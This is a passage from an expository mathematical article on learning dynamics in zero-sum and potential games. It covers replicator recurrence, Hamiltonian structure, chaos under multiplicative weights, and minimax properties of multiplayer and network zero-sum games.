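known as the relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence. The replicator equation makes the first sum change at the rate *E*(*p*, *q*) − *E*(*p*\*, *q*). Every column costs the column player exactly the value *v* against *p*\*, so this rate is *E*(*p*, *q*) − *v*. By the same reasoning, the second sum changes at the rate *v* − *E*(*p*, *q*). When the row player is earning more than the value, the row player drifts away from the minimax strategy exactly as fast as the column player approaches theirs.

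Play never reaches the minimax solution, but its average over time does. In the running example, the logarithm of *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) changes at the rate 5(*q*₁ − 2/5). This logarithm returns to its starting value after each full circuit, so *q*₁ averages 2/5 over the circuit.

A more general argument uses regret, which is how much more a player's best single strategy would have earned than the player did. Legacci and colleagues quote a bound for exponential weights starting from an even mixture: however long play lasts, a player's regret is at most the logarithm of their number of strategies. In a zero-sum game, the actual payments cancel when the two players' regrets are added. Dividing the sum by the elapsed time *T* gives the gap between the most the row player could earn against the column player's average strategy and the least the row player's own average strategy guarantees. With *m*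 rows and *n* columns, this gap is at most (log *m* + log *n*)/*T*. Piliouras and colleagues note that such convergence on average has been the key to solving games such as poker, even though play may be erratic.

With more than two strategies each, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often, although a constant distance does not force it onto a closed curve. This property, known as Poincaré recurrence, follows from Henri Poincaré's theorem, which requires that the motion preserve volume and stay within a bounded region. Volume is preserved when each player is described by the logarithms of the ratios between their probabilities. The row player's log-ratios change at rates that depend only on *q*, and the column player's at rates that depend only on *p*, so neither set of coordinates can spread out or contract by itself. The constant *D* keeps the motion bounded.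 A cloud of starting points that keeps its volume in a bounded region must eventually overlap its own past positions, which is why paths return.

Hofbauer (1996) explains in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* that the first condition holds in every two-player game, and credits Ethan Akin with the discovery. No fully mixed equilibrium of a two-player game therefore attracts all nearby paths, even in a potential game. The second condition fails in a potential game because paths run towards pure strategies, where the log-ratios grow without limit.

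The contrast between the classes also depends on the zero-sum game having a fully mixed equilibrium. In the zero-sum game with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), Left always gives the column player a higher payoff than Right, so play converges to (Top, Left), just as it converges to a pure equilibrium in the reflected game. If some strategies belong to no equilibrium, the dynamics eliminate them, and play then circulates among the remaining strategies. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, describe the circulation in symmetric zero-sum games as a set of coupled oscillators. They write such a game as a sum of simple games, each representing a player as a point in a plane, and the replicator dynamics rotate these points.

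### From closed orbits to a saddle

Close to an equilibrium, linear equations approximate the dynamics well. Take a two-strategy game with a fully mixed equilibrium, let *a* and *b* be the row and column player's four-cell differences, and let *x* and *y* be small deviations of *p*₁ and *q*₁ from their equilibrium values. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *p*₁\*(1 − *p*₁\*)*ay* and d*y*/d*t* = *q*₁\*(1 − *q*₁\*)*bx*.

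Look for solutions in which both deviations are multiples of *e*^(*λt*). Substituting them gives

*λ*² = *ab* × *p*₁\*(1 − *p*₁\*) × *q*₁\*(1 − *q*₁\*).

In the running example, *a* = 5 and *b* = −5, so *λ*² = −1.44 and the eigenvalues, which are the two solutions for *λ*, are ±1.2*i*. Imaginary eigenvalues mean that play rotates around the equilibrium, and a small circuit takes 2π/1.2, or about 5.2 units of time. Reflection changes *b* to 5 and the eigenvalues to ±1.2. The equilibrium is then a saddle, where deviations by the two players in the same direction grow, while equal and opposite deviations shrink.

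Larger games behave similarly. Hofbauer shows that if *λ* is an eigenvalue at a fully mixed equilibrium of any two-player game, so is −*λ*. The squares of the eigenvalues come from the product of the two players' linearised payoff matrices, so reversing one player's payoffs reverses the sign of every square. At a fully mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the eigenvalues are all imaginary or zero, so this reversal makes them all real.

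Games outside both classes can have eigenvalues that are neither real nor purely imaginary. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with a loss of 2, the eigenvalues are about ±0.17 ± 0.87*i*. If both players start with the same uneven mixture, they spiral away from the equilibrium, while certain opposite deviations spiral towards it. Even when all the eigenvalues of a game are imaginary, paths may slowly leave the equilibrium, because small terms that the linear approximation ignores add up over time. Hofbauer found that this is typical of games where each player has three strategies, and remarked that seeing it in simulations takes patience.

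### One energy function, two shapes

A mass on a spring also moves without settling. Its momentum determines how fast its position changes, its position determines how fast its momentum changes, and its total energy stays constant. Physicists call a system Hamiltonian if the slopes of a single energy function determine all its rates of change in this way. The learning dynamics of the running example are Hamiltonian both before and after reflection. The two coordinates are the log-odds log(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) and log(*q*₁/(1 − *q*₁)), and the energy is

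- 5*K*(*q*₁) + 5*K*(*p*₁) in the zero-sum game;
- 5*K*(*q*₁) − 5*K*(*p*₁) in its reflection.

The learning dynamics conserve energy in both classes, and only the shape of the energy function differs. In zero-sum games the function is a bowl, so paths of constant energy circle its lowest point. In potential games it is a saddle, and paths of constant energy lead towards the pure strategies.

Hofbauer gave the corresponding result for any number of strategies. If a game has a fully mixed equilibrium and a positive affine transformation turns it into a zero-sum or common-interest game, then its replicator dynamics are Hamiltonian in suitable coordinates. The energy is again a combination of the logarithms of the players' probabilities, weighted by the equilibrium probabilities, with a plus sign for rescaled zero-sum games and a minus sign for weighted potential games. In 1996 he did not know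 whether any other two-player games had this property. When each player has only two strategies, all games have it, because each player's log-odds change at a rate that depends only on the other's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this to classify all two-player, two-strategy games.

Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, extended the Hamiltonian view to follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of learning rules in which a player chooses the mixture with the highest total score minus a penalty for extreme mixtures. Exponential weights are the case where the penalty is Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. With a sum-of-squares penalty, as long as neither player reaches a pure strategy, Matching Pennies behaves exactly like a mass on a spring, with one player's strategy as the position and the other's as the momentum. Bailey and Piliouras proved that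 these dynamics are Hamiltonian in two-player zero-sum and common-interest games. Their result also covers networks in which each player plays a two-player game with each neighbour. It holds for every zero-sum network, but for common-interest networks only when the players form two groups and interact only across them. In other common-interest networks their energy is zero on every path, so it gives no information.

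Ota and Fujimoto (2025), in *The Hamiltonian of Poly-matrix Zero-sum Games*, object that the 2019 function for networks is conserved but is not a true energy function, because its slopes give the learning dynamics only under an extra constraint on the variables, which the two-player version does not need. Their replacement takes strategies and scores as its coordinates, and its value along any path is the players' total payoff, which is always zero. The constant distance to a fully mixed equilibrium then follows from a symmetry of this energy function, just as conservation of momentum follows from a symmetry in physics. Their proof relies on payments between neighbours cancelling, so it applies only to zero-sum networks.

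Not every plausible learning rule cycles in zero-sum games. Hofbauer discusses a variant of the replicator dynamics, due to the biologist John Maynard Smith, that divides each player's rates of change by that player's average payoff plus a constant. Under this rule, play converges to a fully mixed equilibrium of a constant-sum game. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a rule that weights payoffs by the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities instead of the probabilities. In Matching Pennies, play still cycles, but every cycle takes the same time, whereas larger cycles take longer under the ordinary replicator dynamics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the advantage of defecting becomes the sum of the logarithms of the opponent's two probabilities, which is always negative, so players learn to cooperate.

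### Harmonic games

Legacci and colleagues extended the recurrence result from zero-sum to harmonic games, in which the gains from all single-player switches cancel at every combination of strategies. They proved that the replicator dynamics in a harmonic game with any number of players conserve a function whose level sets are closed surfaces around an equilibrium, and that almost every path is recurrent. In harmonic games of size 2×2, 2×3 and 2×2×2, the paths are periodic. In their simulations of games that mix a harmonic and a potential game, recurrence broke down as the potential part grew.

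They conjectured that recurrence in harmonic games holds for every follow-the-regularised-leader rule. This is true, and the proof extends the argument for zero-sum games. Under any of these rules, a suitable measure of a player's distance from the even mixture changes at a rate equal to the player's current payoff minus what the even mixture would earn. The identity for harmonic games described earlier implies that the sum of these distances, each multiplied by that player's number of strategies, is constant. This keeps the differences between scores bounded. In every game, the dynamics also preserve volume in the space of score differences, because what a player's strategies earn does not depend on that player's own mixture. Recurrence then follows from Poincaré's theorem.

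### Learning in rounds

When players update in discrete rounds rather than continuously, the cycles of a zero-sum game become outward spirals. Each update follows a tangent to the current curve, and because the curve encloses a convex region in the score coordinates, the update lands outside it. Bailey and Piliouras use this geometry to explain why multiplicative weights drives play away from a fully mixed equilibrium towards the boundary of the strategy space.

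In a two-strategy game we can compute the effect exactly. An update of size *ε* by both players multiplies a small area in the plane of log-odds by

1 − *ε*²*ab* × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁).

Areas therefore expand in rescaled zero-sum games, where *a* and *b* have opposite signs, and contract in weighted potential games, where they have the same sign. The factor −*ab* also splits into two parts:

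−*ab* = ((*a* − *b*)/2)² − ((*a* + *b*)/2)².

The game is the sum of a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. The row player's four-cell difference is (*a* − *b*)/2 in the zero-sum game and (*a* + *b*)/2 in the common-interest game. The zero-sum part always expands areas, and the common-interest part always contracts them.

Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, proved that the two effects add up in the same way in two-player games of any size. They wanted to find out where learning is chaotic, meaning that paths from nearly identical starting points separate exponentially fast. If a small set of starting points grows exponentially in volume, it must also grow exponentially in width, so expansion implies chaos. Cheung and Piliouras had already shown this for multiplicative weights in zero-sum games. Cheung and Tao found conditions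 under which the zero-sum part of a game outweighs the common-interest part at almost every point, and showed that multiplicative weights are then chaotic almost everywhere. Unlike zero-sum games, these games have positive volume in the space of all two-player games, so a game with randomly chosen payoffs has a positive probability of being one of them. The chaos is in the players' cumulative payoffs, which determine their strategies.

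Optimistic multiplicative weights reverses the pattern. This learning rule counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the ones before, on the assumption that the next round will resemble the last. It contracts volume in zero-sum games and converges to equilibrium there if players observe payoffs exactly. In potential games it expands volume, and Cheung and Tao show that the cumulative payoffs are chaotic. Volume stays exactly constant if the players update in turn, with the column player responding to the row player's new strategy instead of the old one. When Hofbauer simulated a version of this in two-strategy games, the paths seemed to stay on smooth closed curves.

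### Zero-sum payoffs that change with the players

Learning that climbs a potential, rather than circling a minimax solution, can still come from a zero-sum payoff matrix if the matrix changes during play. *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics* (Yin, Chen and Sinopoli, 2025) proves this for a single population whose members meet at random and play a symmetric game. The share *x*ᵢ of the population using strategy *i* grows at the proportional rate (*Hx*)ᵢ − *x*ᵀ*Hx*, where *H* is the payoff matrix. The game is zero-sum if *Hᵢⱼ* = −*Hⱼᵢ*.

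Their theorem states that whenever these growth rates are polynomials in the shares, some zero-sum matrix *H′*(*x*), whose entries are also polynomials in the shares, produces the same dynamics. For a constant matrix *H*, let *S* be its symmetric part, (*H* + *H*ᵀ)/2, and Ω the remainder, (*H* − *H*ᵀ)/2. Then

*H′*(*x*) = *Sx***1**ᵀ − **1***x*ᵀ*S* + Ω.

Consider the common-interest game in which two players each get 1 if they choose different strategies and 0 if they choose the same one:

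| *H* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*H* is symmetric, so *S* = *H* and Ω = 0. Strategy *i* earns 1 − *x*ᵢ on average, which is the chance of meeting someone who uses another strategy. The formula subtracts one such average from another, so the entry for strategy *i* against strategy *j* is (1 − *x*ᵢ) − (1 − *x*ⱼ) = *x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ:

| *H′*(*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
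|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | *x*₂ − *x*₁ | *x*₃ − *x*₁ |
| 2 | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0 | *x*₃ − *x*₂ |
| 3 | *x*₁ − *x*₃ | *x*₂ − *x*₃ | 0 |

Suppose strategies 1, 2 and 3 have population shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under *H*, their payoffs are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Subtracting the population average of 0.62 gives growth rates of −0.12, 0.08 and 0.18. Under *H′*, the more common strategy in each meeting loses the difference between the two shares, and the rarer one gains it. Strategy 1 therefore has a payoff of 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.12, and the other two have payoffs of 0.08 and 0.18. The average payoff is 0, so the growth rates are the same as under *H*.

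The formula works for symmetric matrices because averaging the payoff difference between strategies *i* and *j* over all opponents *j* in the population gives strategy *i*'s payoff minus the population average. The same argument works for any growth rates that average to zero over the population, as replicator growth rates always do. The theorem also shows that the entries of *H′* can be polynomials of lower degree than the growth rates.

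The original game is still not zero-sum. Yin and colleagues show that two constant matrices produce the same dynamics only if they differ by shifts. No shift makes *H* zero-sum, because the diagonal entries must stay 0 and the two 1s opposite each other across the diagonal do not cancel. *H′* also agrees with *H* only on averages over the whole population. Against an opponent who uses strategy 1, strategy 2 earns 1 more than strategy 1 under *H*, but only 0.2 more under *H′* at the shares above.

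The changing matrix also lacks the properties that distinguish zero-sum games. In the example, the population converges to equal shares and its distance *D* from them falls steadily, whereas *D* would stay fixed under a constant zero-sum matrix. As the population converges, its average payoff rises from 0.62 to 2/3 in the actual game but is always 0 under *H′*. Every polynomial replicator dynamic has a representation of this kind, so having one cannot distinguish zero-sum games from potential games.

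### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, in which players best-respond to past frequencies, also leads to equilibrium in both classes. In continuous time, suitably rescaled, each player's frequencies move straight towards the current best reply. In a common-interest game, these moves can only raise the shared payoff at the current frequencies, so the frequencies climb towards equilibrium, as in the replicator dynamics. In a zero-sum game, consider the gap between the most player 1 could earn against player 2's frequencies and the least that player 1's own frequencies guarantee. This gap shrinks at a rate equal to its size, so the frequencies approach the minimax solutions even if the players' choices keep cycling. Payoff shifts do not change best replies, so both arguments extend to strategically equivalent games. The gap need not shrink this fast when play proceeds in rounds, and Daskalakis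 and Pan found cases where it shrinks slowly.

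## Does the relation extend beyond two players?

The relation between zero-sum and potential games extends only partly beyond two players. With three or more players, the zero-sum condition restricts incentives very little, so the minimax theorem and the reflection theorem fail in general. In networks of two-player zero-sum games, much of the minimax theory still holds, but reflection works only if the network has a particular shape.

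### Adding a passive player

Take any game and add a player who has only one strategy and receives minus the sum of everyone else's payoffs. The new game is zero-sum, and the original players' incentives are the same as before. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this device in their 1944 book, calling the extra participant a fictitious player. Here is Coordination with a passive third player:

| | Left | Right |
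|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −2 |

The equilibria are those of Coordination, with payoffs to the row player of 1, 1 and ½, so a three-player zero-sum game need not have a single equilibrium payoff. Since every two-player game can be extended in this way, three-player zero-sum games are at least as varied as all two-player games and at least as hard to solve. Cai and Daskalakis (2012), in *On minmax theorems for multiplayer games*, note that finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is PPAD-complete.

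The floor and the ceiling can also differ. Suppose player 1 names heads or tails while two other players each show a coin. If both coins show the named side, player 1 pays 50 cents to each of the others, and otherwise nobody pays. By naming each side half the time, player 1 can limit the expected loss to 50 cents, and no strategy guarantees less. But the others, choosing independently, can force an expected loss of only 25 cents. If they show heads with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chances of two heads and two tails are *ab* and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Their product is at most 1/16, so one of them is at most 1/4, and player 1 can name that side. The gap would close if the two opponents could both follow a single coin toss, because they would then act as one player.

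In *Conservation Law of Utility and Equilibria in Non-Zero Sum Games*, Belavkin (2010) nevertheless states the minimax theorem for any number of players. He argues that total utility in a game must be constant, and that a game without this property has left out a passive player. His transformation adds the missing player and also adds that player's payoff to each active player's, which amounts to subtracting the active players' average payoff from each of their payoffs. This average depends on a player's own choice, so the change is not a shift. In Coordination it makes every payoff 0, so every pair of strategies becomes an equilibrium.

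Belavkin's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the transformed game pays the row player 0 and −5 for cooperating and 5 and 0 for defecting. He gives an even mixture as the solution, but defecting pays 5 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An even mixture guarantees only −2.5. Belavkin acknowledges that solutions of the transformed game can differ from rational play in the original.

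### A test for any number of players

Hwang and Rey-Bellet extend the four-cell test for zero-sum equivalence to *n* players. Choosing two strategies for each player gives 2ⁿ combinations. The test adds up all players' payoffs at each combination, then gives that total a plus sign if the combination uses an even number of the players' second strategies and a minus sign if it uses an odd number. The game is zero-sum equivalent exactly when the signed totals add up to zero for every choice of two strategies per player.

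Shifts cancel in the signed sum, just as they do in the four-cell test. For the converse with three players, let *S*(*x*, *y*, *z*) be the total payoff and let 1 stand for each player's first strategy. If the game passes the test, then

*S*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *S*(1, *y*, *z*) + *S*(*x*, 1, *z*) + *S*(*x*, *y*, 1) − *S*(1, 1, *z*) − *S*(1, *y*, 1) − *S*(*x*, 1, 1) + *S*(1, 1, 1).

Every term on the right is independent of at least one player's choice. Subtracting each term from the payoff of one such player is therefore a shift, and after these shifts the payoffs add up to zero.

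The test for zero-sum equivalence is much easier to pass than the test for a potential. If three players have two strategies each, the game has 24 payoffs, and zero-sum equivalence imposes one equation on them. A potential requires each pair of players to have equal four-cell differences for each strategy of the third, which gives six equations, five of them independent. Reversing the signs of some players' payoffs does not change the number of independent equations that define a class, so it cannot turn one class into the other, whichever players are chosen. With two players and two strategies each, each class is defined by one equation.

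The reflection theorem fails for Coordination with a passive player. This game is zero-sum, but reversing the column player's payoffs gives the row and column players the incentives of Matching Pennies, which has no potential. Reversing the passive player's payoffs does leave a potential game, because Coordination was already one. Adding a passive player to Rock-Paper-Scissors with a loss of 2 also gives a zero-sum game, but no reversal of a single player's payoffs turns it into a potential game.

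### Three firms

In two-player games, zero-sum equivalence and a potential together imply dominant strategies, apart from ties. Hwang and Rey-Bellet use a market with three firms to show that this fails with more players. Let the firms produce *x*, *y* and *z*, let the price be 10 − *x* − *y* − *z*, and let each unit cost 2. The first firm's profit is *x*(8 − *x* − *y* − *z*), and the others' have the same form. The game has the potential

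8(*x* + *y* + *z*) − *x*² − *y*² − *z*² − *xy* − *xz* − *yz*.

The three profits add up to terms that involve one firm's quantity each, minus 2*xy*, 2*xz* and 2*yz*. None of these products involves all three quantities, so we can add 2*yz* to the first firm's payoff, 2*xz* to the second's and 2*xy* to the third's, and all three additions are shifts. After further shifts to cancel the remaining terms, the first firm's payoff is

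(8*x* − *x*²) − (8*y* − *y*²) − *xy* − *xz* + 2*yz*,

and the other two follow by rotating the letters. The three payoffs add up to zero. With only two firms this would be impossible, because the term −2*xy* would involve both players' choices and nobody else could absorb it.

No firm has a dominant quantity. The first firm's best choice is 4 − (*y* + *z*)/2, which is 4 if the others produce nothing and 2 if they produce 2 each. In equilibrium all three produce 2, the price is 4 and each firm earns 4.

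In the zero-sum version, the equilibrium also lacks the minimax guarantee. Each firm's equilibrium payoff is 0, but if the second firm produces 4 and the third produces nothing, a first firm producing *x* receives 4*x* − *x*² − 16, which is at most −12.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that an *n*-player game belongs to both classes exactly when, apart from shifts, each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs that groups of *n* − 1 players have in common. With two players, such a group has one member, so each payoff depends only on the player's own choice. With three players, the groups are pairs whose members can still affect each other's incentives.

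Any game among three or more players whose payoffs come from two-player interactions is zero-sum equivalent. The total payoff from an interaction does not depend on a third player's choice, so we can subtract it from the third player's payoff as a shift. Hwang and Rey-Bellet apply this to two-player games with private information, such as one where a player does not know whether the other has common or conflicting interests. If we treat each possible type of a player as a separate player, each type's expected payoff is a sum of two-player payoffs, so the enlarged game is zero-sum equivalent. Minimax results therefore need a stronger condition than zero-sum equivalence.

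### Networks with a minimax theorem

In a network game, also called a polymatrix game, each link joins two players who play a two-player game with each other. Every player chooses one strategy, uses it on all their links and receives the sum of the payoffs. The network is zero-sum if all the players' payoffs always add up to zero. L. M. Bregman and I. N. Fokin studied these games in 1987 and 1998, and Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, showed that a single linear program solves them:

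minimise *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ, subject to *w*ᵢ being at least the expected payoff of each of player *i*'s pure strategies against the others' mixed strategies.

The variables are the numbers *w*ᵢ and the mixed strategies. Each *w*ᵢ is at least the payoff of player *i*'s best reply, which is at least what player *i* receives. Since the players' payoffs add up to zero, the objective cannot be negative. It can be zero only if every player is choosing a best reply, so solutions with an objective of zero are exactly the equilibria. Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. Cai and colleagues also prove this by duality, without a fixed-point theorem. The dual program's objective is never positive, and strong duality makes the two optimal values equal, so both are zero.

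With two players, *w*₁ is the upper bound that the column player's strategy puts on the row player's payoff, and −*w*₂ is the lower bound that the row player's strategy guarantees. The program minimises the difference between them. The constraints are linear because a player's payoff is a sum over links, and each term involves only one opponent's probabilities. In a general three-player game, the payoff multiplies two opponents' probabilities together, so the same program is not linear.

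The total payoff in a network game can be constant without being constant on each link. Cai and colleagues describe a game in which each evader chooses an exit and each inspector watches one exit in their own area. An inspector gets 1 for every evader caught, and an evader who escapes gets 1. The total payoff always equals the number of evaders, but the total on the link between an evader and an inspector is 1 if the evader chooses an exit in that inspector's area and 0 otherwise.

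Such games can still be rewritten as networks of two-player constant-sum games. If we fix everyone's choices except those of two linked players, the zero-sum condition forces their payoffs on the link to pass the two-player four-cell test. The sum of their payoffs on the link therefore splits into two amounts, each depending on only one player's choice. Added up over all of a player's links, that player's amounts must be the same for every strategy, or the game's total payoff would change when the player switched. So we can subtract from a player's payoff on each link the difference between the amount for their chosen strategy and the amount for their first strategy. This makes every link constant-sum without changing any player's overall payoff.

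### Which properties survive

The equilibria of a zero-sum network form a convex set, because they are the solutions of a linear program. A mediator still cannot help the players, because in any coarse correlated equilibrium, the probabilities with which each player chooses their moves, taken separately, form a Nash equilibrium. A player who opts out faces only these separate probabilities, since each payoff is a sum over separate games with neighbours. The players' average payoffs under the mediator therefore meet the program's constraints, and they add up to zero, so the separate probabilities solve the program. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) extends this result to networks in which play moves between states, provided that one player controls the moves out of each state.

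With more than two players, a player's payoff may differ between equilibria. Cai and colleagues place three players in a line and let neighbours play Matching Pennies for stakes of 1. Player 1 can show only heads. Player 2 wants to differ from player 1 and match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 2. In every equilibrium, player 3 shows heads and player 2 shows tails with probability *t*, which can be any value from ½ to 1. Players 1, 2 and 3 receive 1 − 2*t*, 0 and 2*t* − 1 respectively, so player 3's payoff can be anything from 0 to 1.

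Player 3's safest strategy is to mix evenly, which guarantees 0, but player 3 does not play it in any equilibrium. If player 3 did, player 2 would always show tails to beat player 1, and player 3 would then prefer heads.

The equilibria need not be interchangeable either. Suppose three players stand in a circle, and each wants to match the next player and differ from the previous one. If all three show heads, nobody gains by switching, and the same is true if all three show tails. But if player 1 shows tails and the others show heads, player 3 loses to both neighbors, for a payoff of −2, and could get 2 by switching. The equilibria are exactly the combinations in which all three players show heads with the same probability. They form a line segment, which is convex, but a player's equilibrium strategy is part of an equilibrium only if the others choose the same one.

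Cai and Daskalakis describe zero-sum networks as essentially the broadest class of multiplayer constant-sum games that one can hope to solve efficiently. Their results also imply that if all players use learning rules with vanishing average regret, the players' average strategies approach the set of equilibria.

### Reversing signs on a network

Suppose every link in a network is a zero-sum game, in which one player receives *A* and the other −*A*. We then reverse the signs of the payoffs of some group of players.

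- If one of the two players is in the group, both now receive *A* or both receive −*A*, so the link becomes a common-interest game.
- If both players are in the group, they receive −*A* and *A*, and the link stays zero-sum.
- If neither is in the group, nothing changes.

Reversal therefore flips exactly the links between the group and the rest. It can flip every link only if the players split into two sides with no links within either, which is possible when the network has no closed loop with an odd number of links. If every link becomes a common-interest game, the sum of the links' shared payoffs, counting each link once, is a potential. When a player switches strategy, only the payoffs on their own links change, so the sum changes by the same amount as the player's total payoff.

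Ota and Fujimoto write zero-sum and common-interest networks in one formula, in which a sign relates the two players' payoffs on every link, −1 for zero-sum and +1 for common-interest. If the network is two-sided, negating the payoffs of all players on one side changes that sign on every link. A two-player game is the simplest two-sided network. Bailey and Piliouras needed the same two-sided structure for their energy function on common-interest networks.

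If we reverse the inspectors' payoffs in the game of evaders and inspectors, each inspector loses 1 for every evader they catch. The number of evaders who escape is then a potential, because any player's switch changes it by that player's own gain. For an inspector, this gain is the number of evaders they stop catching minus the number they newly catch.

Reversing players' payoffs cannot turn the circle of three players into a potential game, or even a weighted one. Reversing the payoffs of one or two players flips two of the three links, and reversing all three players' payoffs flips none, so at least one link always remains a game of Matching Pennies. If the third player's choice is fixed, the two players on that link have four-cell differences of 4 and −4, whereas a potential would require equal differences.

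Links with additively separable payoffs can be ignored here, because they already belong to both classes. The condition is therefore that the players can be divided into two sides so that every remaining link joins players on opposite sides. For example, in a triangle with one separable link, reversing the payoffs of the player not on that link produces a potential game.

### Recent work on learning

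Zero-sum networks also describe some games whose payoffs change during play. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez et al., 2020) studies populations whose environment changes in response to them. In one model, species play a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, and each also draws on a resource that shrinks relative to the other resources as the species becomes common. The paper treats the environment as another player, with the resources as its strategies. This turns the game with changing payoffs into a fixed network game, including one link from the population to itself. The network is zero-sum after each player's payoffs are multiplied by a suitable positive weight, and play under the replicator dynamics is recurrent, as in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium.

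Ota and Fujimoto (2025) modify the learning rule so that, on a zero-sum network with a fully mixed equilibrium, the distance to that equilibrium shrinks instead of staying constant. In simulations of three-player Matching Pennies, the standard rule circles the line of equilibria, while the modified one converges to it.

Xue and Bailey (2026), in *From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games*, show that many learning rules can be tested on one family of two-player games. In these games, one player chooses a number *u*, the other chooses *v*, and the second pays the first *auv*, where *a* is a positive constant. A network game separates into independent games of this form, after a rotation of the coordinates, if every link is zero-sum, players can choose any numbers, and payoffs multiply neighbours' choices. When all players use the same rule from a broad family based on payoff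 gradients, the rule converges on the network if it converges on each separate game. For suitable starting conditions, the worst-case error on the network equals the largest worst-case error among the separate games.

Suppose each player in the triangle chooses a number, with player 1 receiving *x*₁(*x*₂ − *x*₃) and the other payoffs following by rotation. The network then separates into one two-player game with *a* = √3 and one direction in which all three numbers move together and no player has a reason to change. A gradient version of the optimistic rule described earlier converges in the two-player game when its step size times *a* is below 1/√3, so it converges in the triangle when the step size is below 1/3.

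This reduction does not cover strategies that are probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. When a player's probability reaches 0 or 1, the separate games begin to affect each other.
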